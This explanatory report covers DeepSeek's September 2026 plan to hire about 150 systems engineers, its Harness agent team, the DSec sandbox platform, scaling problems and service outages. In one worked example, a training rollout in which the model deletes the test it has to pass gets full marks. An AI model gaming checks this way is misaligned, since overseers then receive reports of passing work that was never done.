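# DeepSeek's September 2026 plan to hire 150 engineers for systems and applications

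## What did DeepSeek announce in September 2026?

On the evening of 7 September 2026, the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek advertised about 150 engineering jobs. Cui Tianyi, the head of its Harness team, announced them on the social media platform X. DeepSeek makes large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write text and code on request. The new engineers would build and run the systems around these models, and none of the jobs is a research post. Tao (2026) reported the openings on 8 September in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

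Press reports differ by a day on the date of Cui's post. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek再度大规模招人*, written for the business news service Yicai, put it on the evening of 7 September, as did the technology outlet Zhidx (智东西) in *DeepSeek急招150人，会用Agent成了硬性要求* (2026). Baijing Lab (白鲸实验室), in *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026), gave 8 September, and Tao wrote that DeepSeek opened the positions "on Tuesday", which was the 8th. The earlier date is more likely because Yicai and Zhidx both published in the early afternoon of 8 September and both wrote of the night before, while the later date matches the day the news spread.

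### Who said what

Cui published the openings under his own name, as the head of a team. DeepSeek had recruited more formally in June. Jiang Fan (姜凡, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* that the company issued a notice on 25 June through its official WeChat account and its website. DeepSeek said in the notice that it planned to at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026).

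The September openings are DeepSeek's own, not just Cui's. His post included a full job advertisement with a DeepSeek e-mail address for applications. In it, the company described the hiring as a long-term, large-scale commitment and said it mainly sought engineers with two to ten years of experience, though Zhidx noted that it also welcomed new graduates.

Cui said the volume of almost everything DeepSeek handles is rising steeply and its server-side systems will not cope with the future load, so the company needs many engineers to upgrade, maintain and rewrite them. Server-side (or backend) systems are the software on the company's own machines that stores data, schedules work and answers requests.

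The Global Times claimed that the AI race is shifting to systems and applications. The paper belongs to the group that publishes the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. The Global Times based its claim on two commentators from outside DeepSeek: Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, and Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. Both saw the hiring as a sign that the wider industry is turning from developing models towards applying them.

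The newspaper's facts seem reliable, since other outlets report the same number of openings and the same types of job. But not all journalists who read the same post shared the newspaper's interpretation. Long Yue (龙玥), in *DeepSeek大扩招！一口气开放150个后端/服务端工程师岗位*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, saw no change of technical direction in the openings. Long attributed them to engineering debt, the overdue work on systems that piles up when a company grows quickly.

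### DeepSeek and its Harness team

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang had set up earlier, paid for its work at first, and DeepSeek closed its first funding round only in June 2026. The company became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before answering. Zegart and Johnston wrote in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 was built, "sent tremors through markets". DeepSeek released its current V4 models in 2026.

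DeepSeek now most wants experienced engineers who can build a consumer product, a group it did not seek in its early years. According to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, Liang instead built the research team from doctoral students at leading Chinese universities. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that recent graduates held most of the core technical positions.

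The Harness team is new. Cui, who attended the same university as Liang, joined in March 2026 to lead it. Chow (2026) reported Cui's move from Jane Street, a US trading firm, in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*. DeepSeek was already looking for people to work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 postings that month, including one for an "Agent Infrastructure Engineer".

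In May the team began recruiting for a coding agent modelled on Anthropic's Claude Code. *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for AI Coding Agent Team* (Liu) quoted the aim of turning DeepSeek's model capabilities "into leading agents". *DeepSeek’s Harness team rushes to join the global AI agent race* (Chang, 2026) described the goal as agents that turn language models into tools for sale. By 21 June Cui was writing on X that the team was still very short of people. The team released its first product, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August as a preview for developers, and Cui published a small update to it on the same day as the job post.

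The advertisement lists work on agent software alongside data engineering, DeepSeek's online services and the platform that its researchers use, which suggests that not all 150 engineers would join Cui's team.

### How an agent fixes a bug

Most of the systems in the advertisement are used when somebody asks an agent to repair software. Suppose an online shop's program charges for shipping twice whenever an order contains two items, and the shop's owner asks an agent to find and fix the fault.

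A model cannot do this alone because it only receives and produces text. It can propose a correction, but it cannot open the shop's files or run the program. An agent can do both because it is a model with tools such as a command line, a browser or a code editor. The harness is the software around the model that supplies those tools, keeps track of the work and runs each step.

DeepSeek's recruitment notices included the formula "Model+Harness=Agent". Li Shuiqing (李水青, 2026), in *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要*, explained that the harness does everything except the model's own work: it manages the text that the model receives, calls tools, reads and writes files, runs commands and helps to correct results. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，计划所有部门规模扩大至少一倍* (2026), added that the harness determines which resources the model can access and when the work stops.

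For the shop's bug, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It sends this text to DeepSeek through the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches DeepSeek's models. Customers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word.
2. DeepSeek's server-side systems check the account, find a machine with free capacity and pass the text to the model. The model produces its reply one token at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.
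3. The first reply is an instruction to the harness, for example to search the shop's files for the word "shipping". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
4. The next reply is a command to run the program with a test order of two items. A faulty command could delete the shop's files, so the harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where programs cannot affect other systems. The test order shows the double charge.
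5. The model produces a corrected line of code. The harness writes it into the file and repeats the test. If the test fails, the error message goes back to the model for another try. If it passes, the harness stops and shows the user what has changed.

Depending on the product, the harness and the sandbox may each run on the user's own computer or on a company's servers. In either case, the user makes one request, but the harness may send the model dozens. Each is usually longer than the one before, because the harness includes the record of earlier steps along with the new result. An agent can therefore put far more load on DeepSeek's machines than a person who asks a chatbot one question.

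The model itself changes during training, before it reaches the user, and not during this sequence. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that matters especially for agents. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The shop's bug could be one such task. The engineers would give the model a copy of the faulty program and let it try the repair a hundred times. Each complete attempt, from the first search to the last test, is called a rollout. The software would score every rollout by whether the shipping charge came out right, then change the numbers inside the model to make the steps in the successful rollouts more likely.

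Rollouts need sandboxes too, and in much larger numbers. Each rollout needs its own, because two rollouts sharing a sandbox would overwrite each other's changes. A hundred rollouts on each of a thousand bugs would take 100,000 sandboxes, or fewer if the engineers reset and reuse them. DeepSeek has built a platform called DSec (DeepSeek Elastic Compute) to run very many agent sandboxes at once. According to Liu Xiaojie, it hosts thousands upon thousands of them and supports work on the company's next generation of models. One of the two types of job that Cui advertised is for engineers on DSec.

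Cui's list of what is growing covers both training and inference. Training tasks, agent environments and evaluation tasks (tests of what a model can do) are mainly for developing new models, users and requests are part of inference, and data and machines are used for both. This complicates the newspaper's headline, because some of the engineers hired to work on "systems" would help make the next model.

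### Openings, hires and net growth

An opening is an advertised position, whether or not it has been filled. The Chinese reports call it an "HC", from the English word "headcount", and Liu Xiaojie quoted Cui on an unprecedented need for 150 of them. A hire is a person who has taken up a job, and the net increase in staff is hires minus departures over the same period. If DeepSeek hired 100 people for the 150 positions while 30 employees left, its net increase would be 70. An engineer who moved from another DeepSeek team would fill an opening without adding to the company's staff.

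The sources establish only that DeepSeek had openings in September. The Global Times headline, with its "to hire 150 engineers", implies that the company will fill them all. Long estimated that the new positions could enlarge the team by a third or more, but DeepSeek would have to fill nearly all of them and lose few people in the meantime. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* noted that the company had disclosed no recent number for its workforce, so outsiders cannot check the result against official figures.

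Some evidence of actual growth appeared seven weeks later. On 27 October, Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技)'s *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026) cited several unnamed people who said that DeepSeek had been expanding strongly. It didn't say how many people had joined, and it still described the 150 as openings that Cui had advertised. TechNode's English summary of the report, *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), likewise used the phrase "advertised approximately 150 openings". One of Ifeng Tech's sources also said that DeepSeek was telling investors it planned to expand the team substantially. A company raising money has a reason to stress its growth, so the report is better evidence that the team grew than of how much it grew.

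The June notice does not show how many people DeepSeek planned to hire. TechNode reported 33 positions, but Tao and Baijing Lab both described them as 33 job categories, and DeepSeek could hire several people in each. The September figure of 150 refers to individual places. It is also unclear whether those 150 are part of the doubling DeepSeek announced in June or in addition to it, so adding 33 and 150 would not give a total.

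## Which jobs are open, and what would the engineers do?

DeepSeek advertised two kinds of job in September. The server-side development engineer job had six specialisms, which the company calls directions, and the agent elastic computing engineer job had two. "Elastic" computing capacity expands when demand rises and shrinks when it falls. Here the term refers to DSec, the platform that runs the agents' sandboxes.

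DeepSeek had sought similar people in June. *DeepSeek发布招聘广告*, a news flash from Wallstreetcn (2026), listed server-side developers and "Agent Infra" engineers among the vacancies. But the June drive also covered work that the September plan left out. It sought front-end developers, who build the part of a program that users see, and Yicai Global reported that it extended to product development and deep learning research.

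### Server-side development

Zhidx briefly summarised the duties in each server-side area. The work is similar to that at other companies that run large online systems.

Engineers on the **research platform** would build the software that DeepSeek's researchers use to run experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model repairs more bugs after training on longer tasks, and the experiment needs several hundred specialised chips for a week. The platform has to find free chips, give them access to the right data and start the training program. If a machine breaks down on the third day, training should resume from the last saved copy of the model. A researcher could manage this by hand for one experiment, but hardly for fifty at once.

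The **agent framework components** direction covers a unified framework for connecting and running agents. A coding agent and an agent that fills in spreadsheets both need code that starts a command, waits for the result, shortens it if it is too long for the model and tries again after a failure. If each team writes this code separately, each has to debug its own version. Differences between versions can also hurt performance, because a model trained with one file-search tool may do worse in a product whose tool returns results in a different format. Of the eight directions, this one is closest to what Cui's Harness team makes.

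**Research and development efficiency infrastructure** is software for DeepSeek's own programmers. Zhidx described the job as maintaining the internal development platform and the "middle platform" (中台), a Chinese industry term for services shared by many teams. A typical example is an automated build and test pipeline. When a programmer changes the code that counts a customer's tokens, the pipeline assembles the program, runs perhaps several thousand tests and rejects the change if any fail. If they all pass, the pipeline might first install the new version on one machine in a hundred. Alerting software then tracks measurements such as the share of requests that fail, and messages the engineer on duty if that share exceeds a set limit. A slow or unreliable pipeline delays everyone who writes code, so it wastes more working time as the number of programmers grows.

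Engineers for the **DeepSeek API** would develop every stage of the service. The software has to check accounts, enforce any limit on the number of requests, pass requests to the model, send each reply back as the model produces it, and count the tokens for the bill. Much of the difficulty is in handling exceptions. For example, if the connection breaks when the model has produced 300 tokens of a 500-token reply, the engineers need a rule for whether the model stops and how many tokens the customer pays for.

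The direction for **online services** presumably covers the server side of DeepSeek's chatbot, including accounts, saved conversations and uploaded files. Yicai Global put DeepSeek's monthly users at 129 million in June, citing the research firm Quest Mobile. If one in ten of them sent the chatbot five messages on a given day, the servers would receive about 64 million messages. That averages roughly 750 a second, and the rate would be far higher in the busiest hours.

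**Data engineering** is the broadest of the six, because according to Zhidx it runs through every stage from model training to online services. Data engineers build the systems that collect records, clean them and deliver them to whoever needs them. Three widely used open-source tools give an idea of the work:

- Kafka carries a continuous stream of records from one program to another. It also stores them for a time, so a program that has fallen behind can catch up.
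- Spark divides a large calculation among many machines. An engineer might use it to find duplicates in a collection of text that is too big for any single computer.
- ClickHouse is a database for fast calculations over very many records. It suits questions such as what share of sandboxes failed to start in the past hour.

### Agent elastic computing

The elastic computing engineers would all work on DSec, either on the features its users see or on the system software underneath. In *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗*, an article for the technology outlet QbitAI, Mengchen (梦晨, 2026) compared **platform development** to a mix of product management and programming. These engineers find out what users need, then design, build and maintain it themselves.

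Liu Xiaojie reported that DeepSeek wants people for this job who can turn a vague idea into a stable feature. For instance, a researcher might ask for agents to practise on realistic office computers. The engineer would have to work out which programs these computers need, whether they can reach the internet, how many must run at once and how quickly a used one must be reset. The result might be a single command that gives the researcher a thousand fresh desktops.

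**Low-level tuning** concerns the software between the sandboxes and the hardware. Long listed operating system kernels, virtualisation, storage and networks. A kernel is the core of an operating system and divides processor time and memory among programs. Virtualisation makes one physical machine behave like several separate ones, which helps keep a faulty command in one sandbox from damaging another. Storage and networks are heavily loaded when thousands of sandboxes request the same files at once.

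Small delays add up at this scale. If each of 100,000 sandboxes takes five seconds to start, the total wait is about 139 hours, spread over all the machines. An engineer who cuts the start time to half a second saves 125 of those hours every time the researchers launch that many sandboxes. Mengchen reported that DeepSeek gives extra credit to applicants who have pushed an operating system component to the best known performance or to the limit of the hardware.

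DeepSeek also told applicants that their work directly determines the diversity and efficiency of agent training. Faster sandboxes make training more efficient. Diversity depends on the platform because an agent can practise only in the kinds of environment that DSec offers.

DeepSeek plans to change every layer of DSec, from the operating system to the software that schedules the work. It warned that nobody had done many of these things before. In that respect, this job is close to research, although the company advertised no research posts.

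### How one bug repair passes through the directions

The example of the online shop that charges twice for shipping shows how the eight directions could work together. Suppose DeepSeek makes repairing this fault a training task so that its next model fixes such faults more reliably.

A researcher starts the training on the research platform. For each attempt, or rollout, DSec supplies a sandbox with a copy of the shop's program, and the agent framework passes the model's commands into the sandbox and returns the results. In one rollout, the model corrects the faulty line and passes the test, while in another it deletes the test. The scoring software finds no failure in either, so it gives both full marks.

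The platform records both rollouts step by step. Reinforcement learning uses the scores straight away, but DeepSeek could also keep the records and train later models on the successful ones as worked examples. Data engineers would first put the records into a common format, remove duplicates and filter out attempts in which the model tampered with the test. If the filter misses the second rollout, the next model may learn to delete tests. The filter is a program, so it would go through the build and test pipeline before anyone ran it on the full collection.

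After training and evaluation, DeepSeek deploys the new model to the servers that run the API and the chatbot. A shop owner can then send a real fault through the API and perhaps get a working repair in fewer steps. The API software measures how long each request takes and how often requests fail. Data engineers collect these measurements, and researchers might learn from them that long repairs often stop halfway, which would give them a reason to run another experiment.

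The boundaries between the teams are probably less neat in practice, but most of the work in this example happens before any customer is involved.

### Whom the systems serve

Only the API and online services engineers would build systems that people outside DeepSeek use directly. The table lists the most direct users for each job direction, based on the duties reported in the Chinese press.

| Direction | Most direct users |
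|---|---|
| Research platform | DeepSeek's researchers |
| Agent framework components | DeepSeek's researchers and agent developers |
| Research and development efficiency infrastructure | DeepSeek's programmers |
| DeepSeek API | Outside companies and developers |
| Online services | The public |
| Data engineering | DeepSeek's researchers and the teams that run its services |
| DSec platform development | DeepSeek's researchers, for training and testing agents |
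| DSec low-level tuning | The same researchers, through the DSec platform |

Some of these placements are debatable. The build and test pipeline helps the programmers who write the API as much as those who write research software. An agent framework could end up inside a product. Outsiders could also benefit from DSec if DeepSeek open-sources its improvements, as Mengchen expects. Data engineering belongs on both sides because it extends from training to the online services.

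The kind of engineer DeepSeek wants also suggests that much of the work is internal. In Long's summary, the ideal engineer works closely with the researchers, spots their difficulties without waiting for instructions and stays with a solution until it is in use, rather than merely passing requests along.

More recent vacancies would add to the number of these internal users. IT Home (IT之家, 2026), in *DeepSeek招聘新岗位，加码AI智能体开发*, reported on 30 November that DeepSeek was looking for interns and full-time staff for two agent teams. One works on agents for office tasks, and the other on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The new staff would look for weaknesses in the agents, design ways to evaluate them and produce high-quality data. Applicants for the office team need a feel for presenting information and for visual design,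 while those for the computer-use team need to know the software used in some field of work well. These posts are separate from the 150, but the new staff would probably depend on the systems those engineers build. For example, each test of a computer-use agent needs a safe computer for the agent to operate.

The press coverage gives no number of openings for either job or for any of the eight directions. If DeepSeek divided the 150 equally, each direction would have about 19 engineers, and about 38 would work on the API and online services. But the company could just as well want 80 for those two directions. Zhidx thought that server-side development was the main focus of the recruitment. This is plausible, since that job has six of the eight directions, but it covers the research platform as well as the API. So even if Zhidx is right, it is unclear how many of the engineers would work on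 systems for customers and how many on systems for research.

### Experience and location

Zhidx classed the openings as 社招, the Chinese term for recruiting people already in the workforce rather than students on campus. DeepSeek's preference for two to ten years of experience makes sense because the engineers would have to change many of the systems while researchers and customers are relying on them. That is difficult to practise at university.

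Liu Xiaojie reported that DeepSeek may relax its requirement on years of experience for exceptional candidates, while Zhidx wrote that it may relax a requirement on age. Liu's version is more likely to be right, because both outlets gave the conditions in years of work and neither specified an age limit. DeepSeek already welcomes people with less than two years of experience, so the exception would matter mostly to those with more than ten.

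The preferred experience range puts older engineers at a disadvantage but doesn't bar them, since it allows exceptions. They may still feel unwelcome. Zhidx quoted an online comment that the terms practically exclude anyone over 35. An engineer who finishes a master's degree at 25 and works without a break has ten years of experience at 35.

According to Liu, DeepSeek also asks for server-side engineers who do the technical work themselves and are interested in it beyond earning a living. It expects them to be skilled with AI agents too. Most of the posts are in Beijing, but engineers in some of them can choose to work in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek began.

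## Why does growth force DeepSeek to rewrite its systems?

Cui explained the hiring by saying that anything in computing becomes far more complex once there is much more of it. Long quoted Cui as listing data, machines, tasks, users and containers among the things that are growing. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and one machine can run many of them.

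Cui said the old server-side systems are gradually becoming unable to handle future volumes perfectly, but did not say they already fail. Of the work Cui described, rewriting is usually the hardest, because the new software has to do everything the old software did, including things nobody wrote down.

DeepSeek cannot grow just by buying more machines, because a system ten times larger does not behave like ten copies of the small one. The reasons apply to any company. DeepSeek does not publish failure rates for its machines, so the numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

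### Failures become routine

Suppose each machine has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and so a 99.9% chance of getting through it. The chance that 100 machines all get through the day is 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 10,000 machines it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, which is less than one day without a failure in fifty years. On average, ten of the 10,000 machines fail each day.

If one of 100 machines breaks every ten days or so, an engineer can restart it by hand. At the same rate, one of 10,000 machines breaks every 2.4 hours, so the software has to detect the failure and recover without help. Programmers who assumed that every machine would keep working may have to rewrite much of their code, because recovery depends on how each part of the system stores its work.

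The simplest form of recovery is a retry, in which the software sends the same request again, preferably to another machine. This can go wrong if the first attempt partly succeeded. For example, if the billing software charges a customer and crashes before confirming the charge, a retry charges the customer twice. Engineers give each request its own number so that the software can recognise a repeat.

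Long training runs need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Suppose a run uses all 10,000 machines and stops whenever one fails. If the software saves a checkpoint every six hours, the run has only about an 8% chance of reaching the next one. Saving every ten minutes would cut the lost work to about five minutes per failure, or 50 minutes a day, plus the time spent saving and restarting.

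DeepSeek's own past training runs were smaller than this. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper on the hardware limits that large models run into, the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which is 256 machines with eight chips each. At the same failure rate, 256 machines would have a 77% chance of running for a day without a failure and a 17% chance of running for a week without one.

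Engineers can also limit the damage by splitting data across machines. If 100 machines each hold 1% of the chatbot's accounts, one failure affects only 1% of users. If another machine holds a copy of those accounts, users may not notice the failure.

### Slow parts dominate

If 1% of servers are slow to answer at any moment, a request that needs answers from 100 servers is fast only if all 100 are fast. The chance of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such requests are slow.

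Splitting data across machines makes this problem worse, because a task such as counting all active users needs every machine, while looking up one customer's account needs only the machine that holds it. The same thing happens in training, where many chips work on each step and start the next one together, so one slow chip delays all the others.

One remedy is for the software to ask a second server with the same data if the first has not answered within the usual time, and take whichever answer arrives first. Both servers are slow only 0.01% of the time, so the share of slow requests falls from 63% to about 1%. The extra load is small, because the software repeats only about one question in a hundred.

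In reinforcement learning, engineers can start more rollouts than they need and move on when enough have finished. But the slowest rollouts may be attempts at the hardest tasks, in which case the model gets less practice at those tasks.

The calculations for failures and slow servers both assume that trouble on one machine does not make trouble on another more likely. But real machines share power supplies, network equipment and software updates. Suppose the 10,000 machines are in groups of 100, each group has one power supply, and machines fail only when they lose power. If each supply fails on 0.1% of days, DeepSeek still loses ten machines a day on average. However, about 90% of days pass without any failure, and on most of the others 100 machines stop at once. Engineers therefore keep copies of data in different groups.

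Slowness spreads even more easily, because a busy hour affects all servers. A duplicate request will then probably be slow too, and it adds to the load that caused the delay. Engineers therefore limit retries and make the software wait longer before each one.

### Connections multiply

Each of *n* components in a system could connect to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every connection twice, so the number of possible connections is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten components have 45 possible connections, and 100 components have 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

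This is simple counting, so it needs no assumption about independence. It is an upper limit, and most components never exchange anything. For example, the pipeline that tests DeepSeek's code doesn't use the chatbot's saved conversations. But engineers have to secure and test every connection that does exist, and check it again when the software at either end changes.

Engineers can reduce the number of possible connections between components by splitting the system into services that other software can reach only through a fixed interface. If 100 components form ten services of ten, there are 45 possible connections inside each service and 45 between the services, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950. Splitting the system this way often requires a rewrite, because components that used to read each other's data directly now have to request it through the interface.

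A shared channel such as Kafka, which carries streams of records, reduces the number of connections further, because each component only needs to connect to the channel. But if the channel fails, everything that relies on it stops.

### How much traffic does DeepSeek handle?

Outsiders can check only the part of Cui's list that concerns users and requests. The figure of 129 million monthly users in June 2026 comes from a QuestMobile report on the AI app market in the first half of the year, according to Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek修好了，此前崩了近5小时* (2026). Liu had reported in September that DeepSeek ranked third among "AI-native" apps in China, behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million users and Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million.

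QuestMobile's figure does not show how often each person used the chatbot. It leaves out companies that use the API, and probably users abroad. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide* gave a much higher figure of more than 355 million users in February, citing the South China Morning Post. The two figures must count different things, since losing over 200 million users in four months would have been major news.

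DeepSeek said in its September job advertisement that it had tens of millions of daily users. Daily users are a better guide to the load on its systems than monthly users, but "tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million. DeepSeek also had a reason to stress its size, because it was trying to attract engineers.

Token counts come closer to measuring the machines' work, especially now that a single agent can send a model dozens of long requests. Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026), in *DeepSeek大规模招聘*, reported that V4-Flash, one of the V4 models, handled 3.43 trillion tokens a week in May, or about 5.7 million a second, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API. That total was 66% higher than in the previous period and ranked V4-Flash first on the marketplace.

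This is the best public evidence of rapid growth, but it covers only one model, one marketplace and a short time. It leaves out the chatbot and customers who buy directly from DeepSeek. It may also include usage handled by other companies, which can run V4-Flash and sell access through OpenRouter because DeepSeek publishes its models.

On 27 October, Ifeng Tech reported that DeepSeek's models had led OpenRouter's weekly ranking for three weeks running. The ranking shows how DeepSeek compares with its rivals but not how much traffic it has, so DeepSeek could stay first even while its traffic fell.

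### Outages in 2025 and 2026

If growth is straining the systems, DeepSeek's services should fail more often or for longer as traffic rises. The company lists faults on a public status page. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage, One of Its Worst* used that page's records, as did two monitoring sites in IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) and outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026). The table shows some of the longer incidents.

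| Start | What went wrong | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | API outages | About a day each, on consecutive days | Reuters |
| 8 February 2025 | Poor performance of website and API | 18 days | IsDown |
| 13 May 2025 | Website and app unavailable | About 2 hours | IsDown |
| 11 August 2025 | Website and API unavailable | About 2 hours | IsDown |
| 30 March 2026 | Chatbot unavailable | 7 hours 13 minutes | Reuters |
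| 15 September 2026 | Website and API partly unavailable | About 3 hours | Yicai Global |
| 15 October 2026 | Chatbot and API disrupted | Nearly 5 hours | Yicai Global |
| 3 November 2026 | Chatbot and API partly unavailable | 110 minutes | outages.live |

The January 2025 outages fit Cui's explanation well, because R1 had just made DeepSeek famous and users were arriving in huge numbers. The outage of 30 March 2026 fits less well, because it began at about 3:20 a.m. in Beijing, when relatively few people in China would have been using the chatbot. DeepSeek gave no reason for the March outage.

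The number of outages did not rise steadily either. IsDown's *DeepSeek Outage History* listed 55 between May 2024 and spring 2026, with 26 in the last twelve months and 29 in roughly the year before, when DeepSeek was on average a much smaller service.

DeepSeek's reliability looks worse in autumn 2026. Caixin (财新网, 2026), in *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出*, counted 13 faults between the start of September and 15 October. Most were periods of poor performance, but four were partial interruptions. However, outages.live counted only nine incidents in the 90 days to 7 November, half of which lasted about 15 minutes or less. Those 90 days include all of Caixin's period, so the two sources must define an incident differently, and their counts cannot be combined to show a trend.

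The best-documented case is the outage of 15 October, which began at 8:11 a.m. By 9:06, DeepSeek had announced that it knew the cause, but the chatbot failed completely at 9:08 and service did not return to normal until 1:04 p.m. That afternoon, DeepSeek apologised and credited API customers with everything they had spent in the previous week. In its statement, which Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reproduced in *服务中断近5小时，DeepSeek今日致歉*, the company promised a thorough overhaul and the removal of "single-point dependencies", components whose failure stops everything that relies on them.

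The promise is good evidence that some of the systems need redesigning, because it comes from DeepSeek and more machines alone would not fix the problem. But the company did not say that either such a dependency or growth had caused the outage.

Outsiders have offered several explanations. *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (The Paper, 澎湃新闻, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, the head of a research institute, who thought DeepSeek had little computing power to spare. He noted that the company had limited each account to 20 simultaneous requests while testing its V4.1 Flash model. It had also begun charging more at peak times, partly to make the service more stable.

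Tian also explained why the repair could have taken so long. Restarting a large model means loading it into memory again, warming it up and letting users back in gradually. The service may also have lost its cache, a store of earlier results that saves the model from repeating work, so each request would have needed more computing at first. Users also kept pressing the retry button during the morning peak, which multiplied the traffic. Retrying helps when one machine is broken, but it can make things worse when the whole service is struggling.

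An unnamed executive at a cloud company told The Paper that DeepSeek's operations were probably underdeveloped too. A company short of computing power can still turn away some requests and keep the rest of the service running. The executive also said a model company needs safeguards, including a full test environment, gradual upgrades and a way to return to the previous version.

In *崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？*, Zhongxin Jingwei (中新经纬, 2026) reported another theory from an employee of a different model company, who suspected the software that distributes requests among machines at DeepSeek's cloud partners. The employee argued that DeepSeek would have fixed a bug of its own sooner, but this argument is weak because a restart can take a long time. Once the chatbot was working again, it answered that its servers could not handle so many users. This answer is not evidence, because a model has no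 inside information about why its servers failed.

DeepSeek's later faults have mostly been shorter. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026) described a fault during which users saw a notice that the server was busy. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026) recorded a 14-minute fault in DeepSeek's platform service, and IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 4 December 2026* (2026) recorded an 11-minute fault in its search service. It is too early to credit new engineers with any improvement, since people who joined after September would still be learning the systems.

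The outages show that DeepSeek had a reliability problem in 2026, but they are weak evidence about whether growth caused it. They also reveal little about the research systems, because a public status page wouldn't show a failure such as the loss of a week of training.

### Could better design or cloud services replace the engineers?

Better design can save a lot of labour. If ten machines fail every day and an engineer spends half an hour on each, repairs take five hours a day. Software that automatically moves work to healthy machines could remove most of that labour, even as DeepSeek added machines.

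However, engineers have to write this software while the old system is still in use. They usually run the old and new versions side by side, copy the data across, compare the results and move users over in small groups. During that time the company has two systems to maintain. A redesign could therefore increase the number of engineers DeepSeek needs now, even if it reduces the number it needs in a few years.

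DeepSeek could also rent more of its systems from cloud companies. These companies offer databases, storage, message channels and tools for testing code, and their engineers deal with broken machines. For ordinary parts of the API and the chatbot, such as accounts and billing, renting might well be cheaper than building in-house.

Renting is harder for DSec because DeepSeek plans to change every layer of it, which a cloud company's standard service would rarely allow. Renting also makes DeepSeek depend on systems it does not fully control, and the October outage began in such systems if the theory about the cloud partners is right. DeepSeek would still need engineers to spot such a fault and send requests elsewhere.

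So Cui gave a good reason to hire some experienced engineers but did not explain why DeepSeek needs 150. A large group is also harder to manage, because the formula for connections applies to people too. A group of 150 engineers has 11,175 possible pairs who might need to coordinate their work, compared with 1,225 in a group of 50.

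## How does DSec, the platform for agent sandboxes, work?

DSec creates a separate computing environment for each attempt an agent makes at a task, keeps it running while the agent works and then removes it. DeepSeek first described the platform in April 2026, in a short passage of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models. In September, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explained in much more detail how the platform works and reported measurements of several of its parts. These figures are the company's own, as nearly all of the paper's authors, including Liang Wenfeng, work at DeepSeek.

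### Why agents need an unusual kind of platform

Agent training differs in almost every respect from the short pieces of code that cloud companies run for millions of customers. Cloud systems typically start a program, return an answer within moments and discard everything. Many of the programs also start from the same few disk images, files that hold the complete contents of a disk.

Requests come in bursts. One training job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at about the same time. A group of about 160 DSec machines creates around three million sandboxes on a typical day, an average of 35 a second, but more than 5,000 a second at busy moments.

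A sandbox is mostly idle because it has to wait while the model produces the next command. Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. DSec cannot delete an idle sandbox because the next command may depend on a file that the agent edited earlier. Half of the containers in their sample lasted longer than 17.4 minutes, and 1% lasted more than three hours. They occupy memory the whole time, so memory tends to run short before processor time does.

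The environments also vary widely. In one week of early 2026, DSec's containers used 11,266 different base images and 102,171 workspaces, each holding the code for a particular task. Within a single training job, half of the container images were used by three sandboxes or fewer, so keeping popular images ready on every machine helps little. The full collection for that week took up more than 130 TB, far more than one machine can store.

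### The parts of the platform

*DeepSeek-V4* names three main programs, all written in the programming language Rust.

DeepSeek keeps the training software and the sandboxes on separate networks, and every message between them has to go through the gateway, Apiserver. The training software runs on trusted machines with GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run models. The sandboxes run commands that a model wrote, and some can reach the internet. Each sandbox's ID includes which machine it is on, so any copy of Apiserver can forward a message without looking anything up. Engineers can add more copies as traffic grows.

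Edge runs on every machine that hosts sandboxes. It creates the sandboxes, prepares their disks, applies their network rules and frees their resources when they end. Watcher regularly checks whether each machine is healthy and how many sandboxes it holds. If Watcher restarts, it queries the machines again.

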